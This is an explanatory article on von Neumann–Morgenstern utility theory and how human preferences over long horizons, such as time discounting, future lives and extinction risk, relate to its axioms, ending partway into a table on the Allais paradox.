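# Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theory and human preferences over very long horizons

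## What do the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms say, and what does the theorem prove?

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theory is a mathematical theory of choice under risk, where outcomes are uncertain but their probabilities are known. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and added a derivation from axioms in the second edition. They showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions, called axioms, ranks the gambles as if by giving each possible outcome a number and comparing the gambles' averages, weighted by probability. The numbers are called utilities, and a gamble's average is its expected utility. According to Moscati's *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (2016), the theory dominated economists' analysis of individual choice under risk from the early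 1950s to the 1990s, although the economist Paul Samuelson was at first a severe critic.

The theory puts no limit on what an outcome may be, although textbook applications mostly concern money and insurance. An outcome may be a history, meaning a whole course of events, such as an entire life or the entire future of humanity. Critics argue that preferences among such vast histories violate the axioms. Some say that nobody can rank certain pairs of futures, some that certain values outweigh any amount of others, and some that no sensible number can be assigned to an endless future. How serious each objection is depends on which axiom it targets and what that axiom contributes to the theorem.

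### From money to utility

Early probability theorists valued a gamble at its expected gain, which is the sum of each prize times its probability. Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954) rejected that rule. Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal probability. The ticket's expected gain is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Both choices can be right if each man values the ducats by the utility they bring him.

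Bernoulli then assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. A man with 100 ducats who stakes 50 on the toss of a fair coin will end with 50 or 150. With logarithmic utility, that prospect is worth the same to him as having √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, for certain. So although the bet is fair in money, taking it is as bad for him as losing about 13 ducats. For a man with 200 ducats, the same bet is only as bad as losing about six.

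All of this assumed that utility has a size. At the beginning of the twentieth century the ordinalists, among them the economist Vilfredo Pareto, doubted it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates their doubt with a simple example. If you choose tea over coffee and coffee over milk, an observer learns only the order of your utilities. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit your choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Now compare coffee for certain with an even chance of tea or milk. On the first set of numbers the two are equally good (2 against 2), and on the second the gamble is far better (46 against 0). If both sets are equally correct, the instruction to maximise expected utility does not settle whether you should prefer the gamble.

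An observer who sees how a person chooses between gambles learns much more than the order in which that person ranks the outcomes. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had this idea in 1926, and von Neumann rediscovered it in a simpler form. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (2023), dates the theory's recovery to the 1940s, when von Neumann and Morgenstern made preferences the starting point and derived utility from them.

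### The four axioms

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, adding up to one. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a single entry. Three histories will serve as the outcomes:

- A: civilisation flourishes for a million years.
- B: civilisation has one more good century and then ends.
- C: civilisation ends now.

The expression 0.2A + 0.8C stands for a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of C. For any two lotteries X and Y, X ≻ Y means that a person prefers X to Y, X ∼ Y means that the person is indifferent between them, and X ≽ Y means that the person "weakly prefers" X, which is to say either prefers X or is indifferent. The person in the example ranks the outcomes A ≻ B ≻ C.

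The axioms apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z.

- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- *Transitivity.* Whoever weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z weakly prefers X to Z: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers: for every probability p above zero, X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z.
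- *Continuity*, also known as the Archimedean axiom. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some chance of X with Z otherwise is exactly as good as Y: there is a p between 0 and 1 with Y ∼ pX + (1−p)Z.

Completeness is a stronger requirement than it looks, because having no idea how to compare two futures violates the axiom and doesn't count as indifference. Someone who is indifferent regards the two futures as equally good, so a tiny improvement to either would make them prefer it.

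Continuity applies to a choice between certain survival for a century and a gamble that yields either a million good years or immediate extinction. Under Continuity, some probability of extinction is small enough to make the gamble worth taking, and some higher probability is large enough to make it not worth taking, with a tipping point in between.

The definition of a lottery usually includes a further assumption, that the number of stages makes no difference. For example, a 50% chance of getting a 20% chance of A is the same as a 10% chance of A. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states this as a fifth axiom, Reduction. Most authors instead identify a lottery with its final probabilities, which has the same effect.

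The proof relies most heavily on Independence, an axiom von Neumann and Morgenstern never wrote down. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) traces how it entered the theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used "utility" to mean a class of lotteries that a person considers equally good, and they mixed these classes with probabilities as though each class were a single lottery. This makes sense only if replacing one lottery in a mixture with another from the same class leaves the mixture equally good. In symbols, if X ∼ Y then pX + (1−p)Z ∼ pY + (1−p)Z, which is a version of Independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this step with adding masses. But physicists have checked that swapping a body for another of equal mass leaves the total mass unchanged, and Fishburn and Wakker point out that nobody has a comparable result for preferences.

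The omission caused years of confusion. Jacob Marschak and John Nash each stated the condition as a separate postulate in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. Norman Dalkey had worked out in 1949 where the original implicitly assumed it, but few people noticed, and Edmond Malinvaud published the explanation in 1952. The most popular version of the theorem today, which states Independence for strict preference, comes from a 1967 paper by Jensen.

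The case for the condition rests on von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark that the alternatives in a lottery are mutually exclusive. Goods that a person has together can affect each other's value, as a left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, but only one of a lottery's outcomes happens. For example, one lottery might give a 30% chance of B and another a 30% chance of C, with A happening otherwise in both. If A happens, neither B nor C does, so it is hard to see how the prospect of A could make C preferable to B.

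### Building the utility function

The construction starts by arbitrarily setting u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The utility of B is then the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If p is 20%, then u(B) = 0.2.

It already settles comparisons that nobody has put to the person. One option is an even chance of B or C. The other is a 15% chance of A with C otherwise. Since B is exactly as good as 0.2A + 0.8C, Independence allows the gamble to take B's place:

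0.5B + 0.5C ∼ 0.5(0.2A + 0.8C) + 0.5C = 0.1A + 0.9C.

So the even chance of B or C is as good as a 10% chance of A with C otherwise. Since a 15% chance of A is better than a 10% chance, the person must prefer it to the even chance of B or C. Expected utility gives the same ranking. The even chance of B or C has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1, and the 15% chance of A has an expected utility of 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0 = 0.15.

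Independence also implies that a person who prefers A to C will prefer a 15% chance of A to a 10% chance, when the alternative is C. Both lotteries give A in one 10% of cases and C in another 85%. They differ only in the remaining 5%, where the first gives A and the second gives C. The person prefers A to C, and the shared 95% cannot reverse that preference.

The general proof repeats these steps. Take a finite set of histories, and let the best have utility 1 and the worst utility 0. Each history in between has exactly one tipping point, because a higher chance of the best history is always better. Call the tipping point of the i-th history u_i. In any lottery that gives the i-th history with probability q_i, replace each history by its equivalent gamble between best and worst. The result is a single gamble that gives the best history with probability q_1u_1 + q_2u_2 + … and the worst otherwise.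 That sum is the expected utility of the original lottery, so the person prefers whichever of two lotteries has the higher expected utility. A little algebra proves the converse, that anyone who ranks lotteries by the average of some fixed set of numbers satisfies all four axioms.

Histories outside the range from C to A get numbers in the same way. Let D be a billion flourishing years. If A for certain is as good as a 50% chance of D and a 50% chance of C, then 1 = 0.5 × u(D), so u(D) = 2. Let E be a century of misery followed by the end, which the person ranks below C. If C is as good as a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of E, then 0 = 0.9 + 0.1 × u(E), so u(E) = −9.

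Taking the axioms away one at a time shows what each contributes.

Without Completeness, there may be no single tipping point. The person might prefer B to any gamble with less than a 5% chance of A, prefer the gamble once the chance passes 40%, and have no view in between, so no single number describes B.

Transitivity connects the comparisons in the chain of replacements. The even chance of B or C is as good as a 10% chance of A, which is worse than a 15% chance of A. We need Transitivity to conclude that the even chance of B or C is worse than the 15% chance of A.

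If Continuity fails, the tipping point may not exist. Suppose someone prefers A to B, but prefers a certain B to every gamble with any chance of C. Since B beats a 99% chance of A with a 1% chance of C, its utility must be above 0.99. By the same reasoning, it must be above every number less than 1. But it must also be less than 1, because A is better than B. No real number satisfies both conditions. Such a person may still be consistent, but describing their preferences takes something other than a single real number for each outcome.

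Without Independence, every history may still have its tipping point and its number, but a lottery's value need not be the average of the numbers in it. The person could set u(B) at 0.2 and still prefer the even chance of B or C to the 15% chance of A.

These possible failures also answer the worry that the theory is circular. Even if utility is defined as whatever number makes a person come out as maximising its expectation, not everybody maximises expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the method can break down, and it yields no utility function for someone whose preferences violate an axiom.

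### What the numbers mean

The choice of 1 for A and 0 for C was arbitrary. With 100 for A and −50 for C, the utility of B becomes 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−50) = −20. The even chance of B or C now scores −35 and the 15% chance of A scores −27.5, so the 15% chance of A still ranks higher. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if u and v both represent the same person's preferences by expected utility, then v = au + b for some positive number a and some number b. The person's preferences therefore determine everything about the utility function except its zero and unit, which are conventions, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

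Any other change to the numbers alters how some lotteries rank, even if it keeps the order of the histories. Taking square roots, for example, leaves A at 1 and C at 0 but raises B to about 0.45. The histories are still ordered A, B, C, but the even chance of B or C now scores 0.22, which is more than the other lottery's 0.15, so the ranking of the two lotteries flips. The ordinalists were wrong on this point, because choices among lotteries can show whether B should be 0.2 or 0.45, even though choices among sure outcomes cannot.

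Changing the utility scale preserves the ratios between differences in utility. The step from C up to B is a fifth of the step from C up to A on both scales above and on every other permissible one. Ratios between the utilities themselves can change because the zero is arbitrary, so a utility of 0.2 for B does not mean that A is five times as good as B. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

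The numbers don't measure happiness either. A million years contain 10,000 centuries, so someone who added up happiness century by century, and found every century equally happy, would put B at 0.0001 of the way from C to A. The person in the example put it at 0.2, perhaps because they think the next century matters far more than later ones, or perhaps because they value all centuries alike but dislike gambling with extinction. Both attitudes lead to the same choices among these lotteries, and so to the same vNM utility. The proof holds whether or not this utility also measures strength of preference, which economists and philosophers have argued about ever since. According to Moscati (2023), they have also reached no consensus on whether the utility function corresponds to anything in the mind.

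Comparisons between people fail for a related reason. Suppose Ruth's utility for B is 0.2 and Sam's is 0.6, each on a scale from 0 for C to 1 for A. If we add their utilities to choose between a certain B and an even chance of A or C, the gamble wins by 1.0 to 0.8. But numbers ten times as large describe Sam's preferences equally well, and with those B wins by 6.2 to 5.5, even though neither person's preferences have changed. A theory that adds up utilities across people or generations therefore needs a rule for matching their scales, which the theorem does not provide.

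### Description, advice and proof

The essay *On The Independence Axiom* summarises a popular argument: rational agents must maximise expected utility, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved this, and anyone who violates the axioms is open to exploitation. This conflates a theorem, a view about rationality and an argument for that view. People often add a further claim about how humans actually behave.

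As a description of behaviour, the theory has known exceptions. At a 1952 conference in Paris, the economist Maurice Allais presented choices like the following, which Fishburn and Wakker set out. According to Allais, most people would rather have $100 million for certain than a 98% chance of $500 million, but would also rather have a 0.98% chance of $500 million than a 1% chance of $100 million. These preferences violate Independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with each option mixed with a 99% chance of nothing. No utilities fit both preferences. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires u($100 million) to be greater than 0.98 × u($500 million), and the second requires it to be smaller. Results like this led economists to build rival models with weaker forms of Independence, mainly to predict behaviour better.

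The choices Allais described don't settle whether rational people would obey the axioms, because people who make those choices may be making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats expected utility theory as an account of how people should decide, though classical economists often used it as an account of how people do decide. An objection to the theory as advice has to give a reason to think people are right to depart from it, not just show that they do.

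The theorem is valid on either reading. It proves that if the preferences satisfy the axioms, then the utility function exists, and no observed choice or intuition about distant futures can refute that conditional.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* identifies two more premises needed to get from the theorem to advice. The first is that a rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms, and the second is that the function in the theorem is the person's true utility function. If "utility" just means the number constructed from preferences, the second premise is true by definition and only the first needs defending. But someone who uses "utility" to mean how good a history is, measured perhaps in happy centuries, cannot conclude from the theorem that it is rational to maximise expected utility in that sense. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg go further in a 2011 paper, arguing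 in the abstract on PhilArchive that theorems of this type can neither define degrees of belief and utilities nor justify the rule of maximising expected utility.

### The money pump

The best-known argument that rational people would obey the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that a person would accept one by one but that would leave them worse off than at the start. The argument works best against circular preferences.

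Suppose Ana is deciding what her estate will fund after her death. She prefers a forest to a library, a library to an observatory, and an observatory to a forest, and she would pay $10 to act on each preference. Her will currently names the forest, and she has $100. A lawyer offers to change the forest to the observatory for $10, and she accepts. She then pays $10 to change the observatory to the library, and another $10 to change the library to the forest. Her will names the forest again, but she now has $70. Two more rounds would leave her with $10.

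Ana could protect herself by seeing where the trades lead and turning down the first one. But then she keeps the forest when she could have had the observatory, which she says she prefers even at the price. Defenders of Transitivity have also designed more elaborate pumps that work even on people who plan ahead. Few people ever meet such a lawyer, but the problem exists without one. If Ana is offered all three bequests at once, she will prefer another to whichever she picks.

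A subtler reply is that apparent cycles may not be real. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a man who chooses Rome over the mountains because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying home would be cowardly. Staying home is cowardly if he turned down the mountains, but not if he turned down Rome. If he cares about the difference, these are two outcomes, so there are four outcomes in total and no cycle. Taking whole histories as the outcomes already allows for this, since a history includes what the person turned down. But only differences that matter to the person should count, because if any difference could make two outcomes distinct, no pattern of choice would ever count as a violation.

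The money pump is hard to apply to whole histories, because nobody can sell Ana a different future for humanity, and any payment she made would be part of the future she bought. But the argument also works without a seller. Suppose someone prefers history Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Each history lasts a million years, and each preference is strong enough to outweigh the loss of ten years. This person then prefers Y at 999,990 years to X at its full length, Z at 999,980 years to Y at 999,990, and X at 999,970 years to Z at 999,980. After three changes that the person considers improvements, the result is X with thirty years missing.

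Money pumps work most easily against cyclic preferences. Fishburn and Wakker recount that in 1950 the statistician Leonard Savage won Samuelson over to Independence with a related argument from betting losses, though Samuelson soon relied more on the point that the outcomes of a lottery exclude one another. Money pumps are weaker against violations of Continuity. Someone who violates it can be led to pay a fixed sum to remove a minute risk, but they end up with something slightly different from what they had at the start, so the trades don't form a full cycle. Someone who cannot rank two futures has no cycle of strict preferences to exploit, so a money pump against them needs a further assumption about how they trade between options they cannot compare.

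## Does the way people discount the distant future break the axioms?

None of the four axioms involves time. They apply to lotteries over outcomes, and when an outcome is a whole history, its description includes when each event happens. A person can care less about later events, care about all dates equally, or weight dates in some more unusual way, and still satisfy every axiom.

Suppose a government can fund either a programme that saves one life this year or one that saves ten lives in 100 years. Leah discounts lives at 3% a year, which makes the ten later lives worth about half of one life now, so she prefers the first programme. Omar counts every life equally and prefers the second. Tess counts lives fully for the next fifty years and ignores everyone after that, so she considers the second programme worthless. Anyone who ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of a fixed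 set of numbers satisfies the axioms, so all three do if they rank lotteries this way using their own values. Tess's cut-off may be morally indefensible, but it doesn't make her preferences inconsistent.

Some apparent discounting is reasoning about risk. If there is a 1% chance each year that a later government cancels the second programme, it has a 37% chance of lasting the century, and expected utility already accounts for this through the probabilities. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's review *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002) uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later event, and "time preference" only for a preference for having the same utility sooner.

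### What discounted utility adds

Economists usually compare histories with a narrower model, discounted utility, which Samuelson introduced in a five-page article in 1937. It splits a history into periods, gives each period a utility, and adds up the utilities with weights that shrink at a constant rate:

U = u(x_0) + δu(x_1) + δ²u(x_2) + …, with δ = 1/(1 + ρ).

Here x_t is what happens in year t, u measures how good a year is, and ρ is the discount rate. When ρ is 3% a year, δ is about 0.971, so each year counts for about 97% as much as the year before.

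If u counts lives saved, a life saved in 100 years has a weight of 1/1.03^100, or about 0.052, so it takes about 19 such lives to match one life today. In 500 years the weight is about 0.00000038, and it takes 2.6 million lives. Someone who followed the formula to the letter would save one stranger now rather than two million people five centuries from now. Parfit (1981), a philosopher who thought such discounting unjustified, pointed out that at 5% a year, effects on people's welfare next year count for more than a thousand times as much as effects in 200 years. (The ratio is in fact about 16,000.)

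The axioms cannot settle whether Parfit was right, because that is a question about what people should value. He also defended discounting within a single life. As Frederick and colleagues recount his argument, a person's present hopes, plans and loves will survive less and less into the further future, so it cannot be irrational for the person to care less about that future. Someone who expected to live for a thousand years could use this argument to discount the last few centuries. But it does not seem to explain how people actually discount. Frederick found no link between how heavily people discount money and how much they think they change over five years.

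Samuelson did not think the formula described people well, and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that they maximise such a sum. But the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived it from axioms in 1960, which made it look more respectable. His axioms go beyond those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and the most important addition is stationarity. If two histories have the same first year, stationarity requires the person to rank them in the same order after we delete that year and move everything else one year earlier.

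If the value of a history is a weighted sum of yearly utilities, stationarity requires the weights to shrink at a constant rate. Suppose a person is indifferent between one extra unit of utility this year and 1.03 extra units next year. By stationarity, they must also be indifferent between one extra unit in year 50 and 1.03 extra units in year 51, and likewise for every pair of neighbouring years. Each year's weight is therefore the previous year's divided by 1.03.

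The weighted sum needs a separate defence. Adding up the periods assumes that one period's contribution does not depend on what happens in the others. This resembles Independence, but the usual defence of Independence does not carry over, because all the periods of a history happen, unlike the outcomes of a lottery, and so can affect each other's value. Samuelson and Koopmans both conceded this. Samuelson's example was that the wine he drank yesterday and would drink tomorrow could affect his choice between wine and milk today. Over longer periods, a century spent building a cathedral is worth more if the next century finishes it.

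People also often prefer an improving series of outcomes to a declining one, although discounting favours having the best part first. These preferences all conflict with discounted utility but are consistent with the four axioms, since a utility function on whole histories can take any pattern into account. Frederick and colleagues add that, unlike many well-known violations of expected utility, such choices need not violate any principle people think they should follow.

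Preferences can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms even when no constant discount rate fits them. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example from computer science, where designers of programs that learn from rewards usually discount those rewards at a constant rate. A walker must follow a cliff forever along one of three parallel paths, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50, while routes with jumps have utilities of their own. The full set of utilities satisfies the axioms. But with any constant discount factor, the utilities of the high path and four of the routes with jumps imply that the middle path is better than the low one, which contradicts the utilities given for those two paths.

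The paper then adds three axioms. One of them, dynamic consistency, requires a person to rank plans for the later steps in the same order before and after taking the first step. Even with these additions, the discount factor can vary with the situation and the action rather than staying constant, and it can exceed one for a while, provided that discounting sets in eventually.

### Preference reversals

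In a 1981 experiment, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need to receive in a month, a year or ten years to be as happy as with $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which correspond to yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Economists call a discount rate that falls with delay hyperbolic discounting, after curves such as 1/(1 + at), which drop steeply at first and then flatten out.

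A discount rate that falls with delay can produce preference reversals. Suppose Max prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. No constant daily discount factor δ fits both preferences. The first requires u($100) > δu($110). The second requires δ^30 u($100) < δ^31 u($110), which simplifies to u($100) < δu($110) and contradicts the first.

Max can still satisfy the four axioms. His two choices involve four different outcomes, and he can give each a different utility. If he multiplies money that arrives in t days by 1/(1 + 0.2t), then $100 now has a utility of 100 and $110 tomorrow about 92, while $100 in 30 days has a utility of 14.3 and $110 in 31 days 15.3. These utilities fit both preferences, and he violates none of the axioms if he ranks lotteries by their average utility.

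Max's preference reverses when both payments come thirty days later, much as the preference in Allais's choices reverses when the probabilities of both prizes shrink by the same factor. The Allais reversal violates Independence. Stationarity forbids Max's reversal, but none of the four axioms does.

Max's preferences become a problem as time passes. Today he would rather have $110 on day 31 than $100 on day 30. If he still feels the same way about short delays when day 30 arrives, he will then want the $100 at once. A dealer could exploit this reversal. Max starts with a promise of $100 on day 30, pays 50 cents today to swap it for $110 on day 31, and pays another 50 cents on day 30 to swap back. He ends up with the original $100, having paid the dealer a dollar.

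A person's preferences at one date can conflict with their preferences at another, even though each set may satisfy the axioms. *Preferences over Time and under Uncertainty* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2021) makes this explicit by giving a person a separate complete and transitive ranking at every date. The four axioms apply to each ranking separately and do not restrict how the rankings relate to each other. A further principle, time consistency, requires a person to rank the same dated options in the same order at every date.

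Halevy proved that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Time invariance means that a person's attitude to delays stays the same as time passes. So someone who violates stationarity, and whose attitude to delays never changes, must be inconsistent over time. If that attitude changes in the right way, they can remain consistent. Satisfying stationarity doesn't guarantee consistency either. Someone who discounts at a constant 3% this year and a constant 5% next year satisfies stationarity at both dates but may still abandon this year's plans.

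Most experiments do not follow people over time. Frederick and colleagues note that the human preference reversals they review all come from people who stated both preferences on the same occasion. We can only infer that these people would also change their minds thirty days later.

Over centuries, the conflict is usually between different people. The founder of an endowment may want the money to grow for 200 years, while each generation of trustees would rather spend it. They can all satisfy the four axioms, because the axioms apply to one person's preferences at one time and do not require people to agree with their successors or their own later selves.

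A rival explanation of Thaler's falling rates would be a bigger problem for the axioms. In 2001 Daniel Read compared how much people discounted a two-year delay with how much they discounted the three eight-month delays that make it up. The rates for the three shorter delays were about equal, with no sign of falling, but people discounted more in total over the three parts than over the whole.

Suppose one person gives such answers on a single day. She says that $100 now is as good as $110 in eight months, which is as good as $121 in 16 months, which is as good as $133 in 24 months. Asked to compare now and 24 months directly, she says that $100 now is as good as $125 in 24 months. By Transitivity, $125 and $133 in 24 months would be equally good, so her answers violate the axiom if she prefers more money to less.

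Read's results are averages, so they don't show that any individual reasons like this. Still, al-Nowaihi and Dhami cite a 2017 study by Dohmen and others that found the same pattern in large representative samples. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami's model keeps each ranking transitive, but only by treating discounting over a later interval as part of the person's preferences at a later date, which doesn't help when someone gives all the answers today.

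### Lives saved now and lives saved later

Most of these experiments involve modest sums of money and short delays. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked about delays of up to a century. They surveyed some 3,000 households by telephone in Maryland, in the Washington area and across the United States. Respondents typically chose between two equally expensive pollution programmes, one saving 100 lives now and the other saving 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question made the rejected programme more attractive, and the numbers and delays varied between households. The researchers used the answers to estimate how many future lives the median respondent would treat as equal to one life today.

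| Delay | Future lives equal to one life today | Implied yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | about 45 | 3.8% |

The discount rate falls steeply as the delay grows. If the rate for a five-year delay applied over a whole century, it would take almost 20 million lives saved in 100 years to match one saved today. Individual answers also varied widely around the medians. Given a choice between saving 100 lives now and 7,000 in a century, 47% of respondents chose the 100. About 10% chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives.

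None of this violates an axiom. An exchange rate of 45 to one describes a utility function, and a falling discount rate conflicts only with stationarity, which is not one of the axioms. The questions were also unsuited to testing Independence or Continuity, because those axioms are about probabilities and every programme saved a definite number of lives.

It is doubtful that the exchange rates measure the weight people give to future lives. In the Washington poll, 31% of the people who always chose the present programme said that technological progress would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15% said that the future is uncertain. Someone who expects future doctors to save the 200 people anyway chooses the present programme because they don't believe the future one would save 200 additional lives, not because they consider those people less important. Cropper and colleagues acknowledge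 that respondents who relied on technological progress may not have been answering the intended question.

In 2003, Frederick tested how much wording matters by asking 401 people to weigh present lives against future lives in different ways. According to *How to measure time preferences*, he compared seven methods and found lower discount rates when people stated the number of lives that would make two programmes equally good than when they chose between programmes. With many of his formats, people showed no preference for the present generation.

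In one of Frederick's questions, described in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017), registered voters and students chose between saving 300 lives in their own generation and saving 100 lives each in their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Eighty per cent chose the equal split. The medians from the telephone surveys would predict the opposite. If the later generations benefit in 25 and 50 years, the equal split is worth about 100 + 100/6 + 100/11, or 126 present lives, far fewer than 300.

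Graham and colleagues found similar concern for later generations in a representative British survey of nearly 10,000 adults. Respondents chose among three policies that spread benefits differently across the same three generations, first for saving lives and then for flood protection. In both cases, only a minority chose the policy that did most for their own generation.

A single person could give both kinds of answer without contradiction. Cropper and colleagues assumed that a programme's value is proportional to the number of lives it saves. But someone might think that the first 100 lives saved in a generation matter more than the next 200, or value fairness between generations for its own sake. A question that mentions children and grandchildren may also make respondents think of people they wouldn't think of when reading a phrase like "200 lives 25 years from now".

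### How bad people judge extinction to be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a thought experiment of Parfit's to study how people judge human extinction. They described three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Participants who ranked them in that order then said which difference in badness was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dead or that between 80% and 100% dead. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because only extinction destroys the whole future, but he expected most people to disagree.

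Most did. The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States to different versions of the question. In the plain version, among participants who gave the expected ranking, only 23% of the British and 19% of the Americans judged the second difference greater. A reminder to consider long-term consequences raised the figures to 50% and 39%. A description that promised a very long and happy future unless everyone died raised them to 77% and 67%.

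Differences in vNM utility can be meaningfully compared, because every permissible scale preserves the ratios between them. For an expected-utility maximiser, the second difference, between 80% of people dying and extinction, is greater than the first exactly when the person would prefer the certain death of 80% to a gamble with equal chances of no catastrophe and extinction. If the majority's judgements of badness matched their vNM utilities, they would therefore rather accept a 50% chance of human extinction than the certain death of 80% of humanity. That preference would be coherent, and it is the right one for someone who only wants to minimise expected deaths. But the participants judged how bad the outcomes were, rather than choosing between gambles, and many of them might have refused this one.

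The effect of the wording does not reveal an inconsistency either. The version with the happy future describes different outcomes, so we should expect different answers. The plain version does not say what happens after 80% of people die, so one reader may picture a full recovery and another a few miserable centuries, and they would then be comparing different histories. Since each participant saw only one version, nobody contradicted themselves. Schubert and colleagues caution that the answers may not reflect well-considered views, because people often fail to think about the long-term consequences.

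Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found answers that are harder to reconcile. Of 185 Americans, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. Another 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, and extinction had an average rank of 5.3, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. With that average, at most 38% of the second group can have ranked extinction first. The two groups answered almost two years apart, but many people would probably agree with the statement and still not rank extinction first.

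Two experiments by the same researchers tried to change people's priorities. In the first, some of the 1,000 participants began by considering a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median chance of extinction they would require before making its prevention society's top priority from 20% to 9.5%. But when they weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other issues, their answers were almost the same as the other participants'. In the second, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Their priorities did not change, though their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% among people without the training.

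Ignoring that lesson does not violate the axioms, which do not require people to value harms in proportion to the number of victims. The first experiment is more troubling, because people revised the threshold at which extinction should come first but did not adjust their priorities to match. Coleman and colleagues suggest that such priorities may be fairly fixed rather than a product of people's other beliefs.

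### Answers that change with the question

A test for a violation must keep the options the same and change only the question. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment by Roelofsma that comes close to this. He asked one group how much compensation they would want for a nine-month delay in delivering a bicycle they had bought, and the median answer was 250 florins. He asked another group how long a delay they would accept in return for 250 florins, and the average answer was three weeks. A person who gave both answers would be indifferent between prompt delivery and either deal. By Transitivity, that person would also be indifferent between waiting three weeks and waiting nine months for the same compensation, which makes no sense for anyone who wants the bicycle soon.

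Frederick and Read found a similar gap over thirty years. When people named the sum in thirty years that would be as good as $100 today, the median was $10,000. When people named the sum today that would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median was $50. One utility function could fit both answers, but only if raising a payment today from $50 to $100 were worth as much as raising a payment in thirty years from $100 to $10,000.

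One explanation is that people hold both preferences at once, and so violate Transitivity. Another is that they have a definite preference whenever they answer, but it changes from one question to the next. In that case their preferences at each moment might satisfy the axioms, as Max's do, but a utility function that fits today's answers would do little to predict tomorrow's. Or they may have no preference until someone asks, and then put together an answer from whatever the question brings to mind.

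These experiments cannot fully separate the explanations, partly because different people often answered the different questions. But the last explanation fits the details best, because people don't seem to be consulting a settled preference when they answer. Frederick and colleagues report that people who have to name a matching sum often just multiply the immediate reward by two or ten. The first choice in a series also affects the later ones. People are more likely to choose $120 in a year over $100 now if their first question offered $103 for waiting than if it offered $140.

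However, the answers are not random. In the telephone surveys, support for the present programme rose steadily with the share of lives it would save, and people facing longer delays were more likely to choose it, even though different groups faced different delays. Some people also have firmer views. Schubert and colleagues put their question to 71 people who considered reducing the risk of extinction or similar disasters the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% judged extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 95% in the version with the happy future, a difference that was not statistically significant. These people may have settled their views by thinking about the subject, but the researchers also recruited them because they already cared about it.

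If many people have no settled preference between distant futures, their preferences violate Completeness, and a survey that makes them choose will hide this. No utility function then describes what they want, but the axioms can still help them form preferences. Someone who learns that she asked for 250 florins to wait three weeks and the same amount to wait nine months has a reason to change at least one of her answers. The same kind of check works for choices about lives saved in a century.

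## Does expected utility fail when risks unfold or repeat over many years?

Surveys about saving lives now or later leave Independence untested. The standard evidence against it is the Allais paradox, which began with the choices that Allais presented in 1952. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put the best-known version to people in Israel in *Prospect Theory* (1979). The sums were hypothetical and in Israeli pounds, written here as dollars. A draw from 100 numbered tickets gives the same probabilities:

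| Option | Tickets 1–66 | Tickets 67–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| First choice, risky | $2,400 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second choice, safer | $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

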